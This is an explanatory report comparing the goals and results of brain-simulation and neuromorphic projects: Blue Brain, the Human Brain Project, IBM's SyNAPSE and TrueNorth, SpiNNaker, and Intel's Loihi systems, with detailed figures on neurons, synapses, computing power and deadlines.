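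On the lower estimate, an exaflop machine would run a human brain at least 115 times slower than real time, even if it lost no time moving data. The roadmap never specified real time, so this doesn't make it impossible. A ten-second experiment would take about 20 minutes, which a research laboratory could tolerate. Each second of conversation with the TED hologram would have taken nearly two minutes to simulate.

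The rat brain is a better test of whether hardware held the project back, because Markram thought in 2012 that the necessary computer already existed. He wrote that petaflops were enough for a rat brain and that the newest Blue Gene was a petascale machine. In 2020 he said that a human brain would need a computer 1,000 times more powerful than the one his project was using. If he still thought an exaflop was enough for a human brain, then the project's computer ran at about a petaflop, which was enough for a rat brain by his 2012 standard, but the project had no detailed model of a rat brain to run on it.

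Measurement was much slower than computing. In 2005, modelling a single neuron took a three-year doctorate. By 2007 the project had automated the fitting of model neurons to recordings, but researchers still had to make the recordings. Mapping the behaviour of one family of ion channels took the project six years. Markram told Mackenzie that he had expected neuroscientists to put massive amounts of experimental data into open databases with common labelling standards. He said the field was still far from a global standard.

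Faster computers could not have supplied those data, but they would have mattered more at the next stage, because a model of the human brain needs hundreds of times as much computation as a model of a rat brain.

### The Human Brain Project's money and aims

In 2010 Markram's group assembled a consortium to compete for a new kind of European grant, which would give each of two winners up to €1 billion over ten years. The Human Brain Project's proposal, dated October 2010, described its main goal as paving the way "to simulating the complete human brain". The consortium planned to build models of rat, mouse, cat and monkey brains and finally of the human brain, connect them to robots, and compare the robots' memory and intelligence with those of animals and people. It also planned to design and build an exascale supercomputer. Sejnowski, who had expected Blue Brain to fail, was listed among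 the scientists interested in taking part.

The proposal was less confident about behaviour than about scale. It said that even the simplest behaviour from a detailed brain model, such as remembering the location of a reward, would be a major breakthrough. It also aimed to solve the technological problems of simulating the human brain "down to the molecular level". Two years later, Markram said that an exascale machine could not simulate the brain in that much detail.

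The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project in January 2013, along with a project on the material graphene, and work began that October. Haueis and Slaby put the planned budget at €1.2 billion. When the project ended in September 2023, it had received €607 million, about 61 percent of the promised €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, first published by *Nature*, attributes €406 million of this to the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), by the panel that reviewed the project for the Commission, describes the whole €607 million as EU funding.

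The Human Brain Project's €393 million funding shortfall cannot explain why no human brain was simulated. The project's funding supported some 500 researchers at 155 institutions, many of whom worked on brain atlases, medicine, robotics or computer chips. Blue Brain had its own funding from the Swiss government throughout. Even with ten times the simulation budget, Blue Brain would have lacked measurements of most of the brain.

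### The 2014 dispute

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee, Richard Frackowiak and Karlheinz Meier, cut much of its cognitive neuroscience research. A network of 18 laboratories left as a result. Markram said the disagreement was about how to divide the money among the project's branches.

In July hundreds of neuroscientists sent an open letter to the Commission. Yong (2019), in *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*, quotes them as calling the Human Brain Project "not a well conceived or implemented project". They wanted an independent review of its science and management, and threatened to boycott the project otherwise. The *Nature* article reports more than 150 signatures, Haueis and Slaby over 750, and Yong almost 800. The lowest figure probably covers only the scientists who signed at the start.

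The project's board set up a 27-member mediation committee, which reported in March 2015. (Pipa and colleagues give the year as 2014, which must be a mistake, because the committee was responding to the letter.) The committee largely agreed with the critics and told the project to choose concrete objectives it could reach in the time available, reduce the number of activities, bring back cognitive neuroscience, open part of the budget to outside groups, and describe its mission accurately to the public. The board had already voted in February to disband the three-person executive and give its powers to a larger group.

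The project then shifted toward building digital tools for neuroscience, which had become its main aim by the final phase, from 2020 to 2023. In 2016 it opened six computing platforms for purposes such as brain simulation and robotics. It later combined them into EBRAINS, an online service through which researchers share data, models and computing time. Simulation continued, but the project no longer had a target date for simulating a human brain at the level of individual neurons.

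### What the critics thought a simulation was for

The letter was mainly about management and priorities. Other critics doubted that a full-sized simulation would be useful even if the project completed it. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist, told Yong that the plan was circular. Markram wanted a simulated brain for testing ideas about how brains work, but building an accurate one would require those ideas to be very advanced already. She also asked what anyone would learn from having a brain in a computer as well as one in a skull.

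Her objection is weaker against the column than against a complete brain, since a model can be useful before it is right. Markram planned to use differences between the simulated circuit and real tissue to identify which data or rules to check. Such comparisons led to the finding that the overlap of branches predicts most synapses. But a small model serves this purpose as well as a large one. Anne Churchland of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Yong that she could use hundreds of thousands of neurons to study how brains combine sight and sound, and that it was unclear what 70 billion would add.

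Members of the Human Brain Project responded by comparing brain simulation to weather forecasting, which computes the physics of small areas across the whole globe to predict the weather. They argued that only large simulations can show how neurons produce the behaviour of an entire system. Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist with a background in physics, replied that planetary systems "are not about anything other than themselves", whereas a brain takes in information about the world and moves a body. A simulated brain without senses or limbs would leave out the purpose of the brain's activity. The consortium had anticipated this problem and planned to use robots, but it never had a detailed whole-brain simulation to connect to them.

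People also disagreed about whether the impossible goal had done harm. Timothy O'Leary of Cambridge told *Nature* that the project might never have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, defended large projects that gather data without a single target, arguing that the steps towards major goals are often uncertain. Together, these views suggest that Europe may have needed an unrealistic forecast to win funding for useful research, and that the forecast then made the research look like a failure.

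### Markram's reply

When Mackenzie asked him in 2020 whether he had failed, Markram answered that he had not yet finished. He distinguished the media's version of the goal from the scientific goals in the grants, and said his public remarks were "more vision statements". The grants contained milestones with tasks and work packages. Independent scientists reviewed these regularly, and the project amended them when circumstances changed. He counted ten milestones passed, including the automatic fitting of neurons, the rat microcircuit, the wiring of the mouse cortex and an atlas of every cell in the mouse brain. The human brain was not yet on Blue Brain's roadmap.

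Part of the reply is correct. In its 2010 proposal, the consortium promised to pave the way to a simulated human brain but gave no year for it. The original grant proposal, as Pipa and colleagues quote it, similarly described a plan to build a computing infrastructure "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

The dates came from Markram himself, not from journalists. He told the TED audience that building a human brain would take ten years, and he published the chart with the human brain in 2023 under his own name while the Commission was choosing its winners. The human brain was also more than a vision, since the proposal justified its request for an exascale computer by the need to build models of the complete human brain.

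Markram also revised his description of what the simulated brain would do. According to Yong, he said he had never intended it to do much of anything, and that it was a test bed for other scientists' hypotheses. But the consortium had promised "genuinely intelligent robots" as a long-term result.

Markram also told Yong that political resistance, which he called non-scientific, had delayed the project. He did lose control of the Human Brain Project because of the 2014 dispute, but the dispute cannot explain Blue Brain's failure to meet its 2011 and 2014 milestones, which it had already missed or was about to miss when the letter appeared.

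### The assessment of 2024

The Commission's panel (Pipa and colleagues) judged the project favourably. It credited the project with a "new paradigm of digital neuroscience", over 3,000 publications, 12 spin-off companies and a detailed atlas of the human brain with more than 200 maps. EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users when the project ended. The project exceeded its targets on nine of 15 performance indicators, particularly those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. The panel also praised the progress of two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS.

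The panel described the project's specific objective as building a shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience. The project largely succeeded by that standard, though it had chosen the performance indicators itself and the Commission was paying for a review of its own programme. The Commission has also supported that verdict with funding, granting €38 million for a new phase of EBRAINS from January 2024 after rejecting a request for the same sum in March 2023.

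The project fell far short of its 2012 goals. It produced no simulation of a human or rodent brain at the level of detail Markram had described, and it never built its exascale computer. Europe's first exascale computer, JUPITER at Jülich, opened in 2025. The panel's summary does not mention the plan to simulate every neuron in a human brain. Further on, the panel acknowledges that the step from the brain's microscopic parts to behaviour "is still in its early phase", and that simulating large models cell by cell requires more computing power than most researchers can obtain.

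Some scientists who knew the project well were more critical than the panel. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project and a research director at the French agency CNRS, told *Nature* that he saw "bits of the brain" but no brain. Fred Wolf of Göttingen, who had left after signing the letter, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough after ten years but did not see one.

The project did simulate whole human brains with The Virtual Brain, software that it developed further. The software divides the brain into regions and uses a few equations to represent the combined activity of each region's neurons. Scans of a patient determine how strongly the regions connect. Such a model has no individual neurons to count and needs far less computing power than Markram's design, but it has practical uses, such as locating where a patient's epileptic seizures begin. A trial called EPINOV, which started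 in 2019 and recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals, was designed to test whether these models make epilepsy surgery more successful. In July 2024 the panel was still waiting for the results.

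## IBM and DARPA's SyNAPSE: from cat-scale simulation to the TrueNorth chip

Markram's Blue Brain Project used IBM supercomputers to simulate a small piece of cortex in as much detail as possible. Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California used the same family of machines but simplified the neurons and synapses until a supercomputer could hold as many as a large mammal's cortex. The group wanted to design a chip that worked like a brain. In late 2008 DARPA began funding this work through SyNAPSE, short for Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics. "Neuromorphic" describes hardware designed to run spiking model neurons efficiently, and "plastic" means that the synapses change with experience.

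### DARPA's targets

A conventional computer has a separate processor and memory, and spends much of its time and energy moving data between them. In a brain, synapses both process and store information. DARPA estimated that brains were a million to a billion times more efficient than programmable machines in complex, real-world surroundings. *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program* (Modha, 2008) quotes at length from the agency's call for proposals, which asked for electronics that could grow to the scale of a brain and learn the useful features of their surroundings on their own, without a human-written algorithm. The call excluded research that would mainly improve existing technology gradually.

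Defense One's *DARPA seeks to mimic in silicon the mammalian brain* (2008) describes SyNAPSE as a programme of five stages over six years or more. In the first stage, contractors had up to a year to show that the technology was feasible, and the programme would end there if they all failed. The last stage was to produce a set of chips that could drive a robot and interpret its surroundings as well as a cat does. For the first stage, HRL Laboratories in Malibu received $6.2 million, IBM $4.9 million and Hewlett-Packard $1.8 million.

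The numerical targets came at three scales. *A Compiler for Scalable Placement and Routing of Brain-like Architectures* (Srinivasa, 2013) gives HRL's design goal as a million neurons and 10 billion synapses per square centimetre of chip, using one watt. HRL also expected the later stages to produce a technology with about 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses (Nanowerk, 2008). The end goal was a machine with 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, and press accounts usually add limits of one kilowatt of power and less than two litres of volume.

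Those targets are not quite consistent. At HRL's density, 10,000 square centimetres of chip would hold exactly 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses but use 10 kilowatts. A contractor who met the density target would still have had to cut power tenfold to reach the end goal.

Modha did not promise a date for the finished machine. On how soon it would arrive, he wrote in 2008 that the end goal was "inevitable, but is unpredictable".

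### The 2009 simulations

In November 2009 Modha's group and Horst Simon of Berkeley Lab published *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, which won that year's Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing. They had run two networks on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. One network had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and the other had 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses. Each nearly filled the machine's memory.

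The group's question-and-answer page, Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, describes each cell in the model as a point neuron that adapted its firing rate. The synapses reproduced the behaviour of four major types of channel found in the cortex, and learning rules could change the synapses' strengths. The simulator, C2, updated the neurons every tenth of a millisecond.

In the larger network, the likelihood that one type of cell connected to another came from what the group called the most detailed study yet of the circuits in a cat's cortex. The model also included the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain that relays signals to and from the cortex. In the network of 900 million neurons, the connections were random, with set probabilities. Neither network had a visual area, a motor area or the long-distance connections between them, all of which Modha listed as work in progress.

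The group fed the model a stimulus in the shape of the IBM logo and watched activity spread through the layers of the simulated cortex. The pattern in space and time resembled recordings from real brains. In other runs the network switched between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep. Modha warned that the simulator was "NOT learning the IBM logo". These results are evidence that the wiring statistics and the neuron model together produce some realistic large-scale activity, but not that the network could recognise anything.

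Modha said in one place that the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, and in another that it ran 83 times slower. The lower figure probably comes from a run with a lower firing rate. Even at that speed, simulating one minute took almost an hour and a half.

### The projection for 2019

The same page includes a prediction that in 2019 a supercomputer with one exaflop and four petabytes of memory might simulate a human-scale cortex in close to real time.

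The group appears to have calculated the hardware figures by simple proportion. Its figure of 4.5 percent of a human cortex fits the network of 900 million neurons and implies a complete cortex about 22 times larger, with 200 trillion synapses. Multiplying Dawn's 144 terabytes of memory by 22 gives 3.2 petabytes. Dawn ran at half a petaflop, so running the larger network without the 83-fold slowdown would take 0.5 × 22 × 83, or about 900 petaflops. The group got the date by extending the trend in the published rankings of the world's fastest computers by ten years.

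This forecast was about hardware and speed, and it assumed the larger network would run as efficiently as the smaller one. It did not cover behaviour. Modha wrote that neuroscience could not yet provide "a recipe of how to wire up a cognitive system", and he hoped a simulator with realistic ingredients would help researchers find one.

### The dispute over the word "cat"

A few days after the announcement, Markram sent an open letter to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer. He called the claim a "scam", a "hoax" and a "PR stunt", as eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reported. His first technical objection was that point neurons, unlike Blue Brain's, have no branches or detailed ion channels. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) reports that he also judged the simulation to be short of even an ant's brain.

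Modha had addressed part of this complaint before Markram made it. On the day of the announcement, he wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese" and that the cat-scale one does not chase the rat. A year earlier, he had written of the rat-scale model, "it is not a rat brain!" IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) explained that IBM claimed a simulation approaching the scale of a cat's brain in numbers of neurons and synapses.

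IBM was right about the numbers. A cat's cortex has somewhat under a billion neurons and about six trillion synapses, and the larger network exceeded both. Markram's comparison with an ant is wrong by this measure, because an ant's brain has well under a million neurons. It makes more sense if he meant abilities, since an ant can find food and walk home, while IBM's network had no body and no task.

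Markram had a better case about the public's understanding. Modha used the careful phrase "cat-scale", but his own chart of the group's progress labelled the four simulations "Mouse (40%)", "Rat", "One Percent" and "Cat". Berkeley Lab described the run as "near real-time", although it was at least 83 times slower. Two years later, Scientific American still told readers that IBM had simulated the whole cat brain. Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009) admitted to overstating the significance of the announcement the week before. Readers who missed the question-and-answer page could easily conclude that IBM had a working cat's brain in a computer.

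Calling the work a "hoax" was still unfair, because the group had published the simulation's neuron model, wiring and slowdown relative to real time. Markram was also poorly placed to accuse others of exaggeration. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes his own ten-year promise from earlier that year.

Simple neurons suited IBM's aim of designing a chip, but IBM also wanted to test hypotheses about how the brain works. Markram's objection is stronger against this second aim, because a network of point neurons cannot test any hypothesis that involves a neuron's branches.

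### 530 billion neurons on Sequoia

For its next simulations, the group dropped much of the biology in C2 (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, *Compass*, 2012). It had settled on the design of its chip, TrueNorth, and wrote a new simulator, Compass, that behaved exactly as the chip would. C2 stored a strength for every synapse, while Compass stored a single bit recording only whether a connection exists, which cut the storage for each synapse 32-fold. The neurons became simple digital integrate-and-fire units that a chip could implement efficiently.

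In October 2012 the group ran Compass on Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q machine at Livermore with nearly 1.6 million processor cores. The network had 530 billion neurons and 1.37 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and it ran 1,542 times slower than real time.

| Date | Neurons | Synapses | Machine's memory | Time step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 1 TB | 1 ms | 10 |
| April 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 8 TB | 1 ms | 10 |
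| March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32 TB | 0.1 ms | 100–1,000 |
| November 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 144 TB | 0.1 ms | 83–1,000 |
| April 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 256 TB | 1 ms | 388 |
| October 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,500 TB | 1 ms | 1,542 |

Between the last run with C2 and the run on Sequoia, the number of synapses grew 15-fold, while the number of neurons grew 330-fold. The neuron count rose faster because each neuron in Compass has only 256 synapses. The larger C2 network had about 5,500 per neuron, and Preissl and colleagues put the figure for the brain at 10,000. The Sequoia network therefore had more than five times as many neurons as a human brain, but about the same number of synapses.

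The group divided the network into 77 regions, connected the regions according to published studies of the macaque brain, and filled in the connections within each region at random. They ran the simulations mainly to measure how well the simulator used a very large computer. According to Modha's technical report, each test covered 500 steps of one millisecond, so the largest network ran for half a second of simulated time, which took about 13 minutes at the reported slowdown.

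The run is also weaker evidence about memory than its size suggests. Each synapse took one bit, so all of them together needed only 17 terabytes, roughly one percent of Sequoia's memory. The rest was available for neuron settings, spikes waiting for delivery and the program itself. Synapses with individually adjustable strengths would need far more memory.

This time, in both the report and the accompanying web post, IBM stated next to the headline number that it had not built a realistic human brain.

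IBM passed 10¹⁴ synapses seven years before the 2019 date in its 2009 projection, on a machine with less than half of the four petabytes of memory it had expected to need. The projection assumed that a human cortex has 200 trillion synapses, so the network was still about a third short of human scale. The early success also depended on a much simpler synapse than the projection assumed. A human-scale network of C2's neurons and synapses would not have fitted in Sequoia's memory.

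The speed forecast was much less accurate. Sequoia ran at about 16 petaflops on the benchmark used to rank supercomputers. At the same efficiency, running the Compass network in real time would take about 25 exaflops, 25 times what the group had projected. This comparison is rough because the network had many more neurons than a human cortex and because moving spikes takes more of the time than arithmetic does. The projected exaflop machine also arrived late, with Frontier in 2022.

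The Sequoia network performed no task. Modha listed several applications the group had demonstrated with Compass, including character recognition, sound and image classification, and robot navigation. But these used networks designed for particular jobs, and their abilities did not come from the macaque wiring or the size of the Sequoia run.

### How TrueNorth works

IBM presented the finished TrueNorth chip in *Science* in August 2014. It has a million neurons and 256 million synapses, divided among 4,096 identical cores. *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (Modha, 2014) gives its power consumption as 70 milliwatts. IBM had committed to 1,024 cores, or about 262,000 neurons, and quadrupled that target in November 2011.

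Each core has 256 input lines, which IBM calls axons, and 256 neurons. A grid of 256 by 256 bits records which axons connect to which neurons. Every millisecond, the core checks its axons for spikes that are due. When it finds one, it reads that axon's row of the grid, and each connected neuron adds a weight to its voltage. The weight depends on the type of axon, so a synapse is either on or off. Each neuron then applies its leak and threshold. If it fires, the spike travels over a network to one axon, on the same core or any other.

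This design places memory next to computation, and only spikes leave a core. The chip uses little energy because it moves little data and does most of its work only when a spike arrives.

The design also makes a TrueNorth neuron less capable than a neuron in the cortex. Because it sends its spikes to a single axon, it can reach at most 256 other neurons directly. Reaching 10,000 would take about 40 neurons carrying the same signal. The chip's million neurons would therefore provide far fewer distinct neurons in a network with connections as dense as those of the cortex.

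TrueNorth also could not learn while it ran. Users had to work out the connections and weights on another computer and load them into the chip. Modha said the group envisioned later adding synapses that change with experience. The lack of learning was a serious departure from DARPA's original vision of machines that learn from their surroundings, and from the words "adaptive" and "plastic" in the programme's name. The simulated synapses of 2009 could change their strengths, but IBM gave up this ability to get a chip it could manufacture.

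TrueNorth reached a quarter of HRL's target for neurons per square centimetre and well under one percent of its target for synapses. Modha's figure of 20 milliwatts per square centimetre implies a chip of about four square centimetres, so each square centimetre holds around 250,000 neurons and 64 million synapses. HRL's goal was a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. TrueNorth's power use per square centimetre is a fiftieth of HRL's one-watt goal, but this comparison is misleading because TrueNorth has far fewer synapses. If power rose in proportion to the number of synapses, a chip with 10 billion synapses per square centimetre would use about three watts per square centimetre.

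The density target depended on components that no one could yet produce in the necessary numbers. HRL hoped to store synaptic strengths in memristors, devices whose electrical resistance changes with the current that has passed through them. Memristors could be small enough for more than 10 billion to fit on a square centimetre. The working array that Srinivasa presented in 2013 had 1,600, in 40 rows of 40. IBM also began by looking for nanoscale synapses, but it built TrueNorth with an ordinary manufacturing process at Samsung.

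### Ten thousand chips

Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would supply the 10¹⁰ neurons in DARPA's end goal. At 70 milliwatts each, they would use 700 watts, within the one-kilowatt limit. But at 256 million synapses per chip, they would supply only 2.6 × 10¹² synapses, about one-fortieth of the number required.

Reaching 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 390,000 chips, which would contain 390 billion neurons, far more than the laboratory wanted. The chips alone would use 27 kilowatts, and they would also need circuit boards, power supplies and connections to one another. Modha hoped to put 4,096 chips into one rack that would use about four kilowatts, or roughly one watt per chip including the supporting hardware.

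| | DARPA's end goal | 10,000 chips | 390,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ |
| Power of the chips alone | – | 0.7 kW | 27 kW |
| Power with overheads | 1 kW | 10 kW | 390 kW |
| Size | Under 2 litres | 2.4 racks | 95 racks |

With overheads included, even the smaller machine uses ten times the power limit, and both machines are far larger than two litres.

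Compared with a supercomputer, though, the chip was a large advance. Modha calculated that a computer able to run the Sequoia simulation in real time would need 12 gigawatts. TrueNorth behaves exactly like the simulated cores and runs in real time, so about 509,000 chips could replace Sequoia for that network. At one watt per chip, they would need about half a megawatt, which is some 24,000 times less than Modha's figure but still far more than the 20 watts a human brain uses. The saving applies to networks that suit the chip.

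### What IBM assembled and what came next

By the time of the 2014 announcement, IBM had joined 16 chips into a system with 16 million neurons and 4 billion synapses. In 2017 it announced a 64-chip system for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, with 64 million neurons and 16 billion synapses. HRL had expected 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses from the later stages of SyNAPSE, so the new system had nearly two thirds of the neurons but less than a fiftieth of the synapses. It was also one sixty-fourth the size of the rack Modha had aimed for.

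TrueNorth's tasks were useful but narrow. In IBM's demonstration in *Science*, a chip found and labelled people, bicycles and vehicles in street video at 30 frames a second, using 63 milliwatts. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) reports that the chip used about a hundred times less energy on pattern-recognition benchmarks than state-of-the-art conventional computers. Gill Pratt, then the programme's manager, suggested using it in drones and ground robots, which have heavy batteries and limited power.

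DARPA's announcement described SyNAPSE as an effort to build a chip that could handle difficult perception and control tasks while saving a great deal of energy. It did not mention the robot that was to perform at the level of a cat. TrueNorth largely met the announcement's description, and it reached the target of a million neurons on one chip within about six years of the programme's start. Modha acknowledged the limits of the achievement, writing that "we have not built the brain, or any brain".

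TrueNorth was also hard to program. Ordinary software does not run on a machine whose inputs and outputs are all spikes, so IBM had to create a new programming language, libraries and a training course. Most AI researchers were building neural networks that pass ordinary numbers between layers and learn by adjusting precise weights. Such a network could run on TrueNorth only after someone had adapted it to use spikes and the chip's very coarse weights.

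IBM's next major chip in this line, NorthPole, came out in 2023 and removed the obstacle by abandoning spikes. Like TrueNorth, it keeps memory next to computation, but it runs conventional neural networks with ordinary low-precision arithmetic. Modha's group has since built NorthPole systems that run large language models, and promotes them for speed and energy efficiency without setting a target for neuron or synapse counts.

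## SpiNNaker, Loihi and other machines built to a neuron target

Modha's group stopped setting targets for neuron counts, but other engineers have set them and largely met them. At the University of Manchester, Steve Furber's group planned SpiNNaker (Spiking Neural Network Architecture), a computer with a million processor cores that could simulate a billion neurons in real time. Intel promised a machine with 100 million neurons, and later one with a billion. All three machines now exist. Their builders promised hardware, which they could deliver without knowing how a brain works, so a completed machine may still have no network large enough to use its full capacity.

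### A million small processors

Furber had led the design of the original ARM processor in the 1980s. An early conference paper, *SpiNNaker*, gives the project's "eventual goal" as simulating a billion neurons in real time. In *Overview of the SpiNNaker system architecture*, Furber, Lester and colleagues worked out how large a machine this would take.

Furber and colleagues assumed that each neuron has 1,000 synapses and fires ten times a second. A billion neurons then have 10¹² synapses, which need 4 terabytes of memory at four bytes each and receive 10¹³ spikes a second. Handling one spike at one synapse takes about 20 instructions, so the machine must execute 2 × 10¹⁴ instructions a second. A small ARM core executes about 200 million, so the job needs a million cores, with 1,000 neurons on each. They described a billion neurons as one percent of a human brain, or ten mouse brains.

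Each SpiNNaker chip has 18 cores. Sixteen simulate neurons, one manages the chip and one is a spare. Each core has 96 kilobytes of its own memory, and all the cores share 128 megabytes that hold the synapses. Six links connect each chip to its neighbours in a grid whose opposite edges are joined. The full design has 57,600 chips and uses at most 90 kilowatts.

When a model neuron fires, its core sends out a 40-bit packet. Eight bits are for control, and the other 32 identify the neuron. The packet has no timestamp because it crosses the machine in much less than a millisecond, so its arrival time is accurate enough. A router on each chip looks up the neuron's number and copies the packet to every core or neighbouring chip that needs it. The receiving core uses the same number to find a list of synapses in the shared memory, then adds each synapse's strength to the input of its target neuron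 after the specified delay.

Most supercomputers send data efficiently only in large blocks, whereas a brain simulation produces enormous numbers of tiny messages. SpiNNaker's network suits those messages but gives up some reliability. A congested router may send a packet by a longer route or drop it. Furber and colleagues accepted this because brains also work without guaranteed delivery.

SpiNNaker's neurons are software, unlike those of IBM's TrueNorth, which are circuits on the chip. Furber told New Electronics, in *Modelling the brain*, that nobody knew which biological details of a neuron matter for processing information. He said that anyone who builds a neuron into hardware has "taken an irreversible decision that might be wrong".

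### Six years late

Furber gave that interview in 2010, when the layout of the 18-core chip was nearly finished. He expected a 50-chip system by the end of the year, then 500 chips, then 5,000 towards the end of 2011. He expected the full machine "in two years' time", which would have been 2012.

The chip was about half a year late. According to the University of Manchester's *SpiNNaker Project*, the group sent the design for manufacture in December 2010 and received the chips in May 2011. Building larger systems from them took much longer. In June 2013, *Biologically-Inspired Massively-Parallel Computation* (Furber) reported working boards of 864 cores and the first systems with more than one board. *The SpiNNaker Project* (Furber, Galluppi and colleagues) later put the largest delivered system at 2,500 processors, a quarter of one percent of the goal.

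The University of Manchester switched on the million-core machine on 2 November 2018, six years after Furber's first target date. The university's announcement, *'Human brain' supercomputer with 1 million processors switched on for first time*, puts the cost at £15 million. Furber said that a million cores for real-time brain modelling had always been the project's ultimate objective, and that his group had now achieved it. The group had not yet met its target of a billion neurons, which, according to the same announcement, it aimed to model "eventually".

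### One square millimetre of cortex

The largest SpiNNaker simulation with a stated size in the announcement was a model of a piece of cortex with 80,000 neurons. This is almost certainly the model of about one square millimetre of sensory cortex built by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre. That model has 77,169 integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. Neuroscientists use it as a standard test for simulators because its cell numbers, wiring density and firing rates are realistic.

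The announcement described these simulations as real-time, but the first published run of the cortical model on SpiNNaker took 20 seconds for each second of simulated activity. The model took 3 seconds on an ordinary high-performance computer and 2 on a graphics processor (GPU).

Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, then rewrote the software and simulated ten seconds of activity in ten seconds, the first real-time run of this model on any machine. They required each 0.1 ms step to finish within 0.1 ms, because a simulation that is on time only on average would fall out of sync with a robot's body. They also ran the model continuously for 12 hours.

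In the old software, a single core updated its neurons and handled every spike that reached them. Rhodes and colleagues divided this work among five cores. One updates 64 neurons, one generates background input to represent the rest of the brain, and three handle incoming spikes. The five cores exchange results through the chip's shared memory, which keeps many packets off the network.

Bursts of activity were still a problem. The model's neurons produce about 25 spikes per step on average but more than 90 at the peaks, and one spike-handling core can process only about 26. The core discards any spikes it hasn't processed when the step's time runs out. The run lost 0.76 percent of its synaptic events this way, but its firing rates and correlations closely matched those of the conventional simulator, so the losses probably did little harm to this model.

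### What became of the billion

The cortical model occupied 6,050 cores on 404 chips, or 0.6 percent of the million-core machine. Its 77,169 neurons were 0.008 percent of the billion-neuron target. If each chip had held as many neurons as originally estimated, the model would have fitted on five chips.

Each SpiNNaker chip simulated 192 neurons, compared with the 16,000 in the design. Rhodes and colleagues attributed the difference to their model's shorter time steps and many more synapses per neuron than planned. The model needed steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead of the planned 1 millisecond, so the cores updated every neuron ten times as often. Its neurons had about 3,900 synapses each on average.

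The wiring caused a further loss. Furber and colleagues had warned that the machine would be inefficient unless each spike reached tens or hundreds of neurons on a core. In the cortical model, a neuron connects to only about five percent of the others, so a spike that arrives at a core affects about three of its 64 neurons on average, and sometimes none. The core still has to look up the spike's list of connections each time.

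The original estimate was also too optimistic because it allotted all of each core's time to synapses and none to updating neurons. Rhodes and colleagues measured 1.05 microseconds per neuron update. At that speed, updating 1,000 neurons takes slightly longer than a millisecond, so a core would overrun even the longer time step before handling a single spike. Running a billion neurons in real time would require faster neuron software as well as a simpler network.

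If the full machine simulated cortex at the density that Rhodes and colleagues achieved, it would have about 11 million neurons and 43 billion synapses. That is one percent of the promised neurons and four percent of the promised synapses. A mouse brain has more than six times as many neurons. Rhodes and colleagues expected larger networks to run in real time too, because their model already ran across several boards. They also saw ways to fit more neurons on a chip, but even a tenfold increase would leave the machine far short of a billion neurons of this kind.

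SpiNNaker set its speed record in 2019, and other groups kept working with the same model. In *Constructive community race* (2025), Senk, Kurth and colleagues, who include members of the Manchester and Jülich teams, describe this work as a race that drives neuromorphic computing.

The Human Brain Project, which had taken over much of SpiNNaker's funding, also supported BrainScaleS, a machine whose analogue circuits run about 10,000 times faster than real neurons. Pipa and colleagues report that the project turned both machines into services open to outside researchers and prepared the way for a second generation. Manchester developed SpiNNaker's successor, SpiNNaker2, with the Technical University of Dresden. The project's original aim for neuromorphic machines was to model parts of the brain, but as the AI industry grew, interest moved towards using them for AI.

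### Intel's two targets

Intel introduced Loihi, a neuromorphic research chip with about 131,000 neurons, in 2017. In July 2019 Intel (2019) announced Pohoiki Beach, a system of 64 chips with 8 million neurons, and promised to reach 100 million "later this year". Tom's Hardware's *Intel Scales Neuromorphic Loihi to 64 Chips, 8 Million Neurons* reports that in May 2018 Intel had already seen a path to 100 million neurons in one system by the end of 2019. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel’s Neuromorphic System Hits 8 Million Neurons, 100 Million Coming by 2020* gives the planned size of the 100-million-neuron system as 768 chips.

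In March 2020, Intel announced Pohoiki Springs, which had 768 chips and 100 million neurons and used less than 500 watts (Intel, 2020). It was less than three months late.

In October 2020 Intel began a three-year agreement with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre (Intel, 2020). Sandia would start with a system of 50 million neurons and later receive one that "could exceed more than 1 billion". The larger system, Hala Point, arrived early in 2024, according to Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*. If the end of the agreement counts as the deadline, it was a few months late. According to Intel (2024), Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, in a case the size of a microwave oven.

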